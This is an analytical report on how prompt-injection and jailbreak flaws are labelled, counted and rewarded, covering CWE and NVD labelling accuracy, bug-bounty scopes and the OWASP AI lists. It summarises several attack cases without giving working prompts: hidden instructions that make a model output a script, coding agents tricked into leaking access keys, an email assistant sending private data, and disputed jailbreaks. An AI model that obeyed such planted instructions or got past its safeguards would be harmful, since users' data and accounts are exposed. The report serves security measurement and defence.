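CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, overlaps with older entries for command injection (CWE-77), code injection (CWE-94) and cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which an attacker's script runs on a web page that someone else is viewing. MITRE lists all of these in the same overview, as general weaknesses that often appear in AI products. MITRE also gives "Excessive Agency", the name of an OWASP category, as another term for the older entry on unnecessary privileges (CWE-250).

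The overview's two groups also overlap. The AI-specific group has four weaknesses and the general group has 16, but three weaknesses are in both, so the total is 17.

When labels compete, a count based on one label can miss flaws that fit it. CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, already existed when Microsoft published the EchoLeak record in June 2025, and it seems to fit the flaw well. But the record has had only older injection labels, so a search for CWE-1427 doesn't find EchoLeak.

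GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists 19 vulnerabilities with that label, the latest from October 2026. vuln.today's *CWE-1427* lists 17, including a flaw in a Johnson Controls installer that could load an attacker's file instead of the real one. The flaw's description doesn't mention a language model, so someone may have typed 1427 instead of 427, the entry for flaws in how programs search for files. With so few entries, one such error raises the count by about 6 per cent.

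A more basic reason for the low count is that CWE classifies weaknesses, while "prompt injection" usually names an attack. CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* reproduces a comment that labellers should check that the weakness arises when the product builds the prompt, since a different entry might fit better. MITRE acknowledges in its AI overview that common attacks on AI are still hard to separate from the weaknesses behind them.

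### CVE-2024-25639: one prompt injection, three labels

CVE-2024-25639 is a flaw in an AI application that can read documents and web pages. An attacker could hide instructions in a document (prompt injection) that made the model include a script in its answer. The application displayed the answer without removing the script, so the script ran when the user viewed the answer (cross-site scripting).

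The record has three labels: command injection (CWE-77), cross-site scripting (CWE-79) and basic cross-site scripting (CWE-80), a more specific form of CWE-79. The CNA assigned the two cross-site scripting labels. NVD analysts added command injection later, although the attack doesn't involve any system command. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats that label as a mistake, and nobody had removed it.

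None of the three labels is for prompt injection. The choice is defensible under the root-cause rule, because the developers could have prevented the scripting by cleaning the model's answers, however the attacker had influenced them. The entry for unchecked AI output (CWE-1426) might also have fit. But anyone using CWE labels to measure how often prompt injection leads to real vulnerabilities would miss this one.

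Full counting would count CVE-2024-25639 three times, each time as a form of injection. The resulting total of "injection vulnerabilities" would include two duplicates, one for the more specific label and one for the wrong label.

Reports outside the CVE programme can have even more labels. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that can read files and run commands on a user's computer. They gave 521 CWE labels to 342 reports from Reddit and the software site GitHub, an average of about 1.5 each. One Reddit post received five, for problems including exposed data, badly protected passwords and code injection. They point out that a label means only that a report contains evidence of a weakness, because they didn't test whether anyone could exploit it. The total of 521 is therefore not the number of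 vulnerabilities or reports.

### How accurate are the NVD's labels?

Nong and colleagues checked the labels of 15,556 CVEs in open-source software, disclosed between 2017 and 2026, for which the code of the fix was public. They built a tool called CWEAgent that compares each vulnerability with MITRE's definitions, because a model trained on existing NVD labels would learn the mistakes they wanted to find.

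One of the tool's two parts is a classifier, which reads the vulnerability report, the security notice and the code of the fix, then summarises the flaw under headings such as root cause, conditions for an attack and consequences. It has similar summaries of the 842 CWE entries that MITRE allows as labels, including what each entry does not cover. It narrows these entries to a shortlist, scores each candidate and picks the best match. If the match is uncertain, it can look for more evidence in up to three rounds.

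When the classifier disagrees with the NVD, an arbitrator decides whether the NVD's label is defensible. The arbitrator uses a model from a different company, so it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the classifier.

Nong and colleagues tested the classifier and the arbitrator separately. The classifier chose the exact label for 85 of 100 CVEs, and a defensible one for 92. Claude Opus 4.6, given a single prompt, chose the exact label for 74. These CVEs were relatively easy to label because the researchers had kept only those for which two of them agreed that the NVD's label was clearly right. The arbitrator judged another 100 cases, half of them known mislabels, and was correct in 90.

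| Outcome of the audit | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NVD label matches exactly | 7,732 | 49.70% |
| Ambiguous because two entries overlap | 3,890 | 25.01% |
| NVD label is a defensible alternative | 990 | 6.36% |
| NVD label contradicts the evidence | 564 | 3.63% |
| Classifier is wrong and NVD label is right | 2,380 | 15.30% |

The arbitrator accepted about 96 per cent of the NVD's labels as right or defensible, so the first figure does not mean that half of them are wrong. In the last row, the remaining 15.30 per cent, the error was the classifier's. It made unacceptable choices about twice as often as in the test, which is unsurprising because the test cases were easy.

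Two researchers then reviewed all 564 apparent mislabels and confirmed 434, or 2.8 per cent of the CVEs. This means 77 per cent of the arbitrator's flags were correct, compared with 42 of 43 in the test. Mislabels were much rarer in the real data than in the test, so false alarms made up a larger share of the flags.

The arbitrator also missed 8 of the 50 mislabels in the test. If it missed the same share in the full audit, the real number of mislabels would be about 517, or 3.3 per cent. That estimate still excludes cases where the classifier made the same mistake as the NVD, because the arbitrator examined only disagreements.

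The most common error, accounting for 23.1 per cent of confirmed mislabels, was to name a consequence instead of the root cause. In CVE-2026-26014, an encryption program could reuse a number meant to be used only once, so attackers could recover a secret key. The NVD labelled this as exposure of sensitive information. EchoLeak could have been mislabelled in the same way, since its official title also describes a disclosure.

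Another 21.3 per cent of mislabels had the right general type but the wrong subtype, such as writing outside a block of memory instead of reading outside it. A further 19.5 per cent involved the wrong kind of injection. But the 434 mislabels involved 384 different pairs of wrong and right labels, so a short list of automatic corrections wouldn't help much.

Counting weaknesses by broad family would not remove most of the confirmed mislabels, because 80.5 per cent of them crossed from one family to another. It does help with overlap, which is far more common and often means that one label is more specific than the other. Since confirmed mislabels are under 3 per cent of all cases, totals for large families are probably fairly reliable, more so than those for small categories.

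Among the AI software in the audit, the label contradicted the evidence in about 6 of 390 CVEs in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and in 1 of 102 in OpenClaw. Both rates are below the average, so outright labelling mistakes don't seem unusually common in AI products. But the audit can't show how well labels work for closed products like Microsoft 365 Copilot, because outsiders can't inspect the fix.

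Imprecise labels are much more common than wrong ones. More than 16 per cent of label assignments used entries that MITRE discourages or prohibits. Exact matches ranged from 39 per cent for CVEs assigned by Red Hat, a software company, to 84 per cent for those from Wordfence, a security firm that specialises in the website software WordPress. Some of this difference probably reflects the kinds of flaws each organisation handles, since cross-site scripting is common in website software and easy to label. Severe vulnerabilities were labelled no better than moderate ones.

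Nong and colleagues also conclude that label quality has declined, but the support for this is weaker. They cite a fall in the share of exact or defensible matches, from 86 per cent for 2017 to 78 per cent for 2026. Nearly three-quarters of that fall comes from cases where their own classifier was wrong and the NVD was right. The share of labels contradicting the evidence was 1.0 per cent for 2017, peaked at 6.1 per cent for 2019 and was 3.1 per cent for 2026.

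Mosievskiy (2026), in *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, got higher agreement with a simpler method. A language model assigned one of 205 weakness types to each of 244,866 labelled CVEs, using only the written description. It matched the NVD's label exactly in 73.1 per cent of cases, and agreement rose to 84.5 per cent when Mosievskiy counted a general entry and a more specific one beneath it as equivalent.

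The NVD's analyst and the model can make the same mistake when a description mentions only a flaw's consequence, so the higher figure doesn't show that Nong and colleagues were too harsh. Mosievskiy reviewed 100 disagreements and judged the model's label clearly better in 72 and the NVD's clearly better in 3. But Mosievskiy isn't a CWE specialist and counted a more specific label as an improvement, so the 72 are not all NVD errors. Both studies suggest that much of the apparent inaccuracy comes from the choice between general and specific labels.

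### How labels become the CWE Top 25

MITRE uses CWE labels to produce an annual ranking of the most dangerous software weaknesses, the CWE Top 25. For each weakness, it counts the CVE records with that label over about a year and calculates their average severity. It rescales both numbers to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies them:

score = frequency × average severity × 100

A weakness with a rescaled frequency of 0.2 and a severity of 0.8 scores 16. Splitting a category affects the result, as it did in the invented example. If labellers divided the same vulnerabilities equally between two more specific entries with the same severity, each would score about 8 and could rank below a weakness that scores 10.

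A change in labelling method affected the rankings in MITRE's 2025 Top 25 list. MITRE had previously converted labels to a shorter list of entries called View-1003, which has no entry for heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122), a kind of memory error, so that label became the more general "out-of-bounds write" (CWE-787). For 2025, MITRE used the original labels. Heap-based buffer overflow and the similar stack-based type both entered the Top 25, while out-of-bounds write fell from second place to fifth. The new method probably explains much of this movement, though real changes in the vulnerabilities may have contributed.

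The cut-off at 25 can also make a small difference look important. MITRE's *News & Events* (2024) announced a supplementary list of weaknesses ranked 26th to 40th, which MITRE still considered common and severe enough to cause concern.

Prompt injection has almost no chance of entering MITRE's Top 25 under its own label. Nong and colleagues' sample alone has 2,506 CVEs labelled as cross-site scripting, while GCVE lists 19 for prompt injection. If MITRE's formula used 2,506 as the highest count and 19 as the count for prompt injection, prompt injection would score less than 1 out of 100 even at maximum severity. Its absence from the Top 25 therefore can't show that it is harmless. Many attacks that use prompt injection count towards other weaknesses, and others never receive a CVE.

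### Missing labels and the surge in CVEs

Until April 2026, the US standards agency NIST, which runs the NVD, aimed to add its labels and scores to every CVE, a process it calls "enrichment". But NIST (2026) reports that CVE submissions grew by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST enriched almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, a record, but couldn't clear a backlog that began in early 2024. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of CVEs recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025.

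Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority for enrichment to vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, those in software used by the US federal government, and those in critical software such as operating systems and login systems (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*, 2026). Other CVEs stay in the database but are marked "Not Scheduled" for enrichment. NIST also moved unenriched CVEs from before March 2026 into this category, though users can ask it to analyse particular ones.

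A CVE without enrichment may still have a label from its CNA. But CNAs vary in how precisely they label, and not all supply full details. In May 2026, the CVE Program had more than 500 CNAs and recognised 261 of them for enriching their records. The labels available to analysts therefore depend increasingly on which CNA assigned the CVE.

Changes in the share of vulnerabilities that receive labels distort comparisons over time. If a type of AI vulnerability occurs 1,000 times each year and the share with a label falls from 90 to 60 per cent, the count falls from 900 to 600 although the vulnerabilities are just as common. The unlabelled vulnerabilities are also unlikely to be a random sample. The NVD gives priority to flaws in an AI assistant used by the federal government, but usually not to those in a small company's AI agent unless someone exploits them. Counts based only on NVD labels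 will therefore probably overrepresent the products of large vendors.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that, under the new policy, NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when a CNA has already supplied one. EchoLeak would probably have only Microsoft's higher score under this policy. Rankings that use severity, including the CWE Top 25, may therefore depend more on vendors' assessments of their own products.

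Automatic labelling could fill in some of the missing labels. In a small trial by Nong and colleagues, people took a median of 4.2 minutes to label a CVE, while an automated tool, CWEAgent, took about a minute and cost 7 cents. They calculated that one copy of the tool, running 160 hours a month, could clear a backlog of 27,000 CVEs within a few months.

That calculation assumes 3,500 new CVEs a month, which is roughly how many NIST enriched each month in 2025, not how many arrived. At the 2026 pace of about 9,500 a month, one copy of the tool would fall slightly behind. Several copies would keep up, but Nong and colleagues tested the tool only on software with a public fix, and they would still have people make the final decisions.

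A wrong label can remain for a long time without further review. In CVE-2026-28211, a program ran text from a log file as Python code, but the flaw is labelled as database query injection. NIST had not scheduled the record for enrichment, so none of its analysts was due to check it.

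## Is a prompt injection or a jailbreak a vulnerability?

The developers could have prevented CVE-2024-25639 by cleaning their model's answers before displaying them, so the flaw had an obvious fix and fitted the CVE system. In other cases, only the model's tendency to follow instructions in its input seems to be at fault. Security teams disagree about whether that tendency is a vulnerability. Their answers affect the counts, because a problem that no CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) accepts as a vulnerability gets no CVE identifier, and therefore no CWE label or NVD score.

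### Two attacks, usually with different victims

In indirect prompt injection, the kind behind EchoLeak, a third party plants the instructions, for example in an email, and the victim is usually the person using the assistant. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instructions. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse, such as advice on making weapons. The attacker in a jailbreak is normally the user, and the people harmed later may never have used the product.

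Prompt injections and jailbreaks overlap. A stranger's email could contain instructions that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse, and a direct injection that draws out forbidden content is hard to tell from a jailbreak. Vendors' rules therefore depend more on who is harmed than on what the attack is called.

### A fault without a faulty line of code

The CVE definition, based on damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, suits ordinary programming mistakes. A developer finds the mistake, lists the affected versions and releases a fixed version. Some prompt injections fit this pattern too. For example, CVE-2024-3303 covers one in the software platform GitLab. The copy of the record at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, lists the affected versions as 16.0 onwards and the fixed versions as 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. A company running GitLab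 could check its version number to see whether it had to update.

A language model has no equivalent line of code to correct. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that its developer adjusted in training, and more training usually makes an attack succeed less often without ruling it out. MITRE writes in its entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, which GCVE reproduces, that "there is often no way for the model to differentiate" malicious instructions from legitimate ones. *No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security company Zafran, adds that the cause might lie in the model, the data it retrieves, the tools it can use or the way a customer set it up. A single identifier with one responsible vendor and one list of versions is therefore poorly suited to describing these attacks.

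### The CVE Program, NVIDIA and CERT/CC

A CVE Program working group was still drafting a position on AI in January 2025, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the programme. By October, the group had a draft playbook that covered prompt injection and placed most problems in the applications built on models rather than in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). Board members discussed the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. Under the CNA rules, a product's use of AI can't by itself determine whether a CNA assigns a CVE ID, but a CNA can still refuse to assign one to a prompt injection if it concludes that the behaviour is not a vulnerability.

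NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether a CVE would help users find and fix a problem in that particular model rather than only restate that all models are open to this class of attack. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is nearly always no. It compares the model to a database that runs a malicious query. The database is working as designed, and the mistake belongs to the application that let the query through. NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training, because the poisoned file is a distinct thing that people can track. NVIDIA publishes models as well as the software that runs them, so its argument doesn't simply pass the blame to other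 companies.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, uses a broader definition. It defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy, so the code doesn't have to be faulty. In April 2025 it published a vulnerability note on two jailbreaks that worked against chatbots from several companies, though it considered them low in severity on their own. A count of CERT/CC's notes would therefore include jailbreaks that wouldn't qualify for the CVE list under NVIDIA's two questions.

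### What four companies accept and pay for

Most researchers meet the question in bug bounty programmes, through which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what the attacker gains. An injection that exposes another user's data or performs privileged actions in that user's name is "Critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything and "Important" if the victim has to click. Microsoft doesn't regard extracting the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, as a vulnerability. Its *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer versions of Copilot, uses these ratings in deciding payments.

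Google launched a separate AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. In *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) direct reports of harmful content to the feedback function in each product, because it records the model version and context that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. An indirect prompt injection should qualify for the programme if it alters a victim's account or leaks a victim's data. Google pays for attacks with those effects, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that the programme includes attacks that rely on interacting with a language model. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* is therefore too broad when it lists prompt injections among the exclusions.

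OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that pose a real risk "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". It runs alongside the company's older security programme, and staff can move reports between the two. The 7 May 2026 version of Anthropic's policy limits its main programme to infrastructure and code.

| Company | Accepts | Sends to another channel | Excludes | Pays |
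|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (consumer Copilot) | Prompt injection that harms another user | Harmful content, which researchers can report as "AI derived harm" and which gets no severity rating | Injection that affects only the attacker; leaks of the system prompt | $250 to $30,000, with a normal limit of $8,000 for manipulating a model's answers |
| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account or leak data | Jailbreaks and harmful content, to in-product feedback | Rewards for jailbreaks and alignment problems | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
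| OpenAI | Third-party injection that works at least half the time | Unauthorised access, to the security programme; some jailbreaks, to private programmes | Jailbreaks in general | No amounts in the launch announcement; $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology |
| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks and harmful content, to an email address | File changes in a mode where the user has agreed to accept edits automatically | $100, at its discretion, for a report that leads to a security warning in the documentation |

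The companies with explicit rules on indirect injection broadly agree that it can count as a vulnerability when it harms another user. They differ on what proof they require and where other reports should go. Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, whose public safety programme excludes jailbreaks, so researchers can be referred to a programme that doesn't cover what they found.

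A company can exclude jailbreaks from a bounty and still consider them harmful, or even call them vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, which it defined as "a vulnerability" that consistently gets past the model's safety measures on many topics. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000, in a private programme whose members sign a non-disclosure agreement. Both companies treat some jailbreaks as serious but keep them separate from ordinary software flaws.

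### Three disputes over what counts

Security engineer Aonan Guan and two Johns Hopkins researchers, named in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* as Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, showed that indirect injection could make coding tools from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub give away secret access keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes the companies' responses. Anthropic raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, paid $100 and added to the security advice in its documentation. GitHub first called the finding a "known issue" that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of them assigned a CVE or published an advisory. Guan objected that people still running older versions might never learn they were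 exposed, because the scanners companies use to find outdated software look for CVEs.

The $100 Anthropic paid matches the rate in its May 2026 policy for reports that lead to a documentation change. A small payment makes sense if the user is responsible for avoiding the danger and the company only has to warn them. That payment is harder to reconcile with a rating of 9.4, which is "critical" on the usual scale.

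In the second case, the vendor refused to treat the finding as a vulnerability. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports a prompt injection in a coding assistant. Tenable, a security company, first approached GitHub in July 2025 and submitted the finding to Microsoft in August. The vendor replied that the problem "is not a security issue" because it should be handled by Workspace Trust, a feature that asks users whether they trust a folder before its contents can do much. Tenable published the finding anyway. The disagreement is partly about how users behave. The vendor has a point if users can be expected to open only folders they trust, but developers routinely open code written by strangers.

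VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVEs as a CNA, later used similar reasoning to withdraw an identifier. It published CVE-2026-35022 for Anthropic's Claude Code in April 2026 and had rejected the record by the end of May, because Anthropic's help text warned users to run the mode in question only in trusted directories. GCVE's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026) gives the conclusion as "intended and described behavior rather than a vulnerability". A related record published the same day as the first was not rejected. NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail* marks it "Disputed" and lists a severity of 8.4 from VulnCheck. It concerns ordinary command injection, not prompt injection. An analyst who drops rejected records and keeps disputed ones, which seems sensible, would count only the second.

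The third dispute was over the word "jailbreak". In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots and said they showed the model giving useful information on explosives, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak must get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Those safeguards are separate classifiers, programs that check for dangerous material independently of the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company found some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only public information. Pliny counted getting the model to answer after it had refused as a jailbreak, while Anthropic required a defeat of the whole system. Under Pliny's definition nearly every model has jailbreaks, as Anthropic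 more or less acknowledged when it called coaxing models past refusals a longstanding limitation.

### Do the arguments for refusing hold up?

NVIDIA's comparison with a database works fairly well for jailbreaks. When a user persuades a chatbot to give advice that its developer wanted to withhold, nobody has read or changed another person's data or files, or stopped the service. If overriding the developer's instructions counted as a loss of integrity, any disobedient answer would be a vulnerability.

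For indirect injection, the comparison supports a narrower conclusion than vendors sometimes draw. The attack crosses a boundary between two people, and The Next Web points out that a stolen access token does the same damage however the thief obtained it. NVIDIA would attach the CVE to the application instead of the model, but that doesn't justify the application's vendor recording nothing.

Whether a flaw can be fixed is also a weaker test of whether it is a vulnerability than it seems. A developer may be unable to stop a model from obeying hostile text, but can limit what the model is able to reach or send. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and did the same in 2026 with another Copilot data leak, CVE-2026-24301, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. The CVE rules use fixability mainly to decide how many identifiers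 to assign, and they allow for components that nobody can use safely. Being unfixable therefore doesn't by itself exclude a flaw from the CVE system. OpenAI's bounty applies something close to a fixability test to flaws outside its listed categories, considering them only if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That is reasonable for a company deciding what to pay for, but less so for a public register.

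A model can give different answers to the same input, so vendors want evidence that a result isn't a fluke. OpenAI's threshold is success in at least 50 per cent of attempts. An injection that works 20 per cent of the time falls well short, yet an attacker who sends it to ten people has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰), if the attempts are independent. Small samples also make the threshold unreliable. In ten trials, an attack with a true success rate of 40 per cent meets the threshold 37 per cent of the time, while one with a true rate of 60 per cent misses it 17 per cent of the time. CNAs already give CVEs to conventional security flaws that depend on lucky timing. Reporting the success rate and the number of trials would be more informative than reporting a pass or a fail.

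Whether an identifier would help depends on who has to act. Guan's argument is strong for a tool that customers install, because they can use an identifier tied to version numbers to see whether they need to update. If the vendor runs the chatbot and has already fixed it, customers have nothing to install, and the benefit is a public record that others can cite and count. A CVE that recorded only that a certain model is open to jailbreaks would give defenders very little information.

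At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security described CVE as a naming system, and Ray Carney of Tenable said that a CVE record identifies a vulnerability but doesn't indicate whether to fix it first. On that view, assigning a CVE to a minor prompt injection doesn't exaggerate its severity, though vendors may worry that an identifier makes a flaw look more serious than it is. Assigning more CVEs does add to the workload, and participants were already complaining of duplicates and false positives.

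### Recording flaws instead of vulnerabilities

Another option is to replace "vulnerability" with a broader term. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that outsiders report "AI flaws", a term that covers safety problems and other undesirable effects as well as security. A jailbreak, a biased answer and a data leak would all qualify. The paper recommends a standard report form that would record details such as the system's version, the policy that the behaviour violates and how widespread it is. It also recommends that developers run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Because one jailbreak often works on several companies' models, it proposes a centre that would pass each report to everyone affected.

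This would remove the need to prove that a jailbreak damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. It would also make room for success rates, which have no standard field in a CVE record. But the boundary dispute would shift to which effects are undesirable. The volume of reports could also be enormous. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a software engineer's blog post, puts the number of free jailbreak demonstrations on social media at thousands a week. Without a rule for merging duplicates, a count of flaws would mostly measure how many people are jailbreaking models.

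The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, already uses a broad definition. Its taxonomy covers security, ethics and performance, and an early entry records gender bias in the language model BERT. In AVID, a "vulnerability" describes a way in which AI systems fail, and a "report" documents one example of it. Many reports can support one vulnerability, much as many news articles support one incident in the AI Incident Database. This handles repeated jailbreaks better than a separate identifier for every successful prompt, but it gives "vulnerability" a different meaning from the one used in the CVE list. Adding the two databases' totals together would mix bias in a model with bugs in a particular release, and might count some security flaws twice.

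### What the scope rules do to counts and pay

A jailbreak reported by email, through a feedback button or in a private programme with a non-disclosure agreement may lead to a better model without leaving any public trace. Public counts are therefore lowest where companies have set up separate channels, which makes them a poor measure of how often the problem occurs. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain and those involving adversarial attacks on AI. Such a study can include only the cases that a CNA agreed to record.

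Bounty figures suggest that CVE records may be missing many prompt injection findings. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, reported that validated AI vulnerability reports rose by 210 per cent in 2025 and prompt injection findings by 540 per cent, according to tianpan.co. GCVE lists 19 CVEs in total under the prompt injection label. The growth in reports has to be read alongside a 270 per cent increase in the number of programmes with AI in scope. If all three percentages cover the same period and customers, AI reports per programme fell by about 16 per cent, while prompt injection findings per programme rose by about 73 per cent.

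Companies can also stop counting a problem because it is common. Anthropic warns in its policy that it will probably close new reports of one kind of permission bypass in Claude Code as duplicates while it works on a general fix, and it pays only once for several vulnerabilities with the same cause. Microsoft normally doesn't pay for reports of a pattern while it is investigating broad mitigations for it. These rules avoid paying repeatedly for one repair, but paid reports of a widespread weakness may therefore fall sharply before anyone has fixed it.

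The bounty for reporting a flaw can depend on how it is classified. Under Microsoft's consumer Copilot programme, a well-documented critical flaw earns up to $8,000 as "Inference Manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection, $12,000 as information disclosure and $20,000 as command injection. All three labels are plausible for a flaw like EchoLeak, which affected a product outside this programme and whose CVE record mentioned both disclosure and command injection. Microsoft pays only the highest award for which a submission qualifies. A researcher with such a flaw could therefore earn up to $12,000 more if it is classified as command injection rather than prompt injection, although Microsoft makes the final decision and the bounty category needn't match the CWE label.

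Special events can dominate the totals too. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports more than $17 million in rewards across all products for the year. An invitation-only AI event in Tokyo that April produced over 70 reports and more than $400,000 in rewards. Six months later, Kotsovinos and Flynn wrote that Google had paid about $430,000 in total, over all years, for AI-related issues. If the two figures use the same accounting, nearly all the money came from that one event, and a chart of AI flaws by payment date would show a spike in April because Google had invited people to look for flaws that month.

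## What sets the order of the OWASP lists for AI?

OWASP used expert opinion to rank the first two editions of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, the list for software built on large language models (LLMs). The third edition, from August 2026, gives three quarters of the weight to a vote among security practitioners and one quarter to recorded incidents. Prompt injection ranks first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, as Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Public records give an incomplete picture of how often prompt injections happen, because vendors handle many of them through bounties, feedback forms and private programmes.

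### Three editions of the LLM list

The first edition appeared in 2023, and the "2025" edition followed in November 2024. The ranks below come from Respan (2026), a comparison published by a company that sells tools for testing AI agents.

| Entry in 2026 | What goes wrong | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer didn't intend | 1 | 1 | 1 |
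| Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches someone who shouldn't have it | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The system has more power to act than its job requires | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | A model, dataset or tool from outside turns out to be unsafe | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone plants harmful data or hidden behaviour in a model | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, slows the service or lets someone copy the model | 4 and 10 | 10 | 6 |
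| Misinformation | A wrong but believable answer influences a decision or an action | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | Instructions or documents meant only for the model leak out | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search that selects documents for the model has flaws | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 2 | 5 | 10 |

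Unbounded consumption has two ranks for 2023 because OWASP formed it from two entries on that year's list, model denial of service and model theft. OWASP dropped another 2023 entry, insecure plugin design, and excessive agency and supply chain now cover its subject.

These changes make the ranks hard to compare across editions. A merged category contains at least as many cases as the larger of its parts, so in a ranking by number of cases it should hold its place or rise. But unbounded consumption started at tenth, six places below model denial of service. That can easily happen in a vote, where people judge each new label afresh. A new name can also change what an entry is about. "Overreliance", which meant trusting a model too much, became "misinformation", which concerns the wrong answer.

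In 2026, OWASP widened existing entries instead of adding new ones. Prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images or audio, and improper output handling includes insecure code written by coding assistants. According to Respan, OWASP did this because thin new categories would have fragmented the list without improving it. That seems sensible, since splitting disclosure in two was enough to change the top of the invented ranking. But some entries now cover more cases than they did under the same name in 2025.

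OWASP also numbers its entries by rank, so the numbers change whenever the order does. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition. An analyst who charted "LLM06" across both years would be treating agents with too many permissions and chatbots with runaway bills as the same risk.

### The agentic list and its overlaps

OWASP's second AI list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, covers systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the list's first edition to 9 December 2025, eight months before OWASP used incident data to rank the LLM list.

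The LLM list is meant for applications in which the model is one component. The agentic list is meant for models that use tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems. Many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two, and according to Respan, OWASP advises reading both lists. The lists also overlap because the LLM list includes excessive agency, which is largely about tools and permissions.

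The next table compares the two lists. The types in it are an interpretation of OWASP's definitions. A cause starts a failure, a consequence is the resulting harm, and a missing control is a limit or check that the developer should have built in.

| Entry on the LLM list | Type | Overlaps on the same list | Closest agentic entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Cause | Can lead to most of the others | Agent goal hijack |
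| Sensitive information disclosure | Consequence | Hidden context exposure | None |
| Excessive agency | Missing control | Unbounded consumption, if an agent gets stuck in a costly loop | Tool misuse and exploitation; identity and privilege abuse |
| Supply chain | Cause | Data and model poisoning | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| Data and model poisoning | Cause | Supply chain | Memory and context poisoning |
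| Unbounded consumption | Missing control and consequence | Excessive agency | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| Misinformation | Consequence, and a cause of later failures | Improper output handling, if the wrong answer is insecure code | Human-agent trust exploitation; cascading failures |
| Hidden context exposure | Consequence | Sensitive information disclosure | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Cause | Sensitive information disclosure | Memory and context poisoning |
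| Improper output handling | Missing control | Prompt injection, if injected instructions produce the unsafe output | Unexpected code execution |

The other two agentic entries, insecure communication between agents and rogue agents, have no close equivalent on the LLM list.

Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes an email summariser that can also send messages. If instructions hidden in an incoming email made it send out private data, the attack would begin with prompt injection, succeed because of excessive agency and end in disclosure. Ranking these three categories against each other means comparing a method of attack, a weakness in the system and a harm.

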